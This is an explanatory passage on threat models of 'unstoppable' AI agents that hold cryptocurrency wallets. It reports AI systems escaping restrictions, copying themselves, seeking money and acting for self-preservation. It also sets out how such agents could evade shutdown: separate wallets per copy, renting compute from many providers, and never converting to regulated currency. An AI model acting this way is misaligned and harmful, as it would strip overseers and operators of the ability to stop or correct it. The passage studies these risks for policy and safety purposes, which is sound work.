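Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, some of which may have cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. Someone could release such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself. Allen and colleagues worry that it might seek money and try to preserve itself, because both would help with almost any goal. No platform operator could suspend it on a blockchain.

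*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that it may be nearly impossible to stop an agent from trading cryptocurrency to pay for computers that it then uses in cyberattacks. Conventional companies still have some control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, but an agent that both earns and spends cryptocurrency might never need to make that exchange.

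Regulators would also have trouble deciding whom to hold responsible. Allen and colleagues note that US money transmission rules apply mainly to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency or administer it for others, and treat ordinary users differently. An agent that holds its own key and pays other agents directly may not rely on any such business. If nobody directs its transactions, it is unclear who counts as the operator.

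The research that Allen and colleagues cite shows models copying themselves on a single machine. In another study, models could complete many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers, but not the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. AI has improved quickly since then, so those results are weak evidence about what the newest models can do.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on the Solana blockchain that its developer calls unstoppable. The agent's current rules became permanent on August 2, 2026, when the developer gave up the power to change them. It continues to run only if Solana keeps running, its wallet has money, a computer produces the proofs it needs, and someone signs the data it receives about its surroundings. The operator pays the network fees and controls both the signing key and the computer, and can stop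 the agent by turning off one machine.

An agent would be much harder to stop if it could earn its own money, rent its own computers and copy itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that some AI and cloud services already accept cryptocurrency, which would let an agent pay for them without a bank account. A developer with access to the agent's money could stop all the copies by withdrawing the funds if they shared one pool, but not if each copy had its own wallet. The companies renting out the computers could still cut off any copy they recognized, but that copy might already have paid another company to run it.
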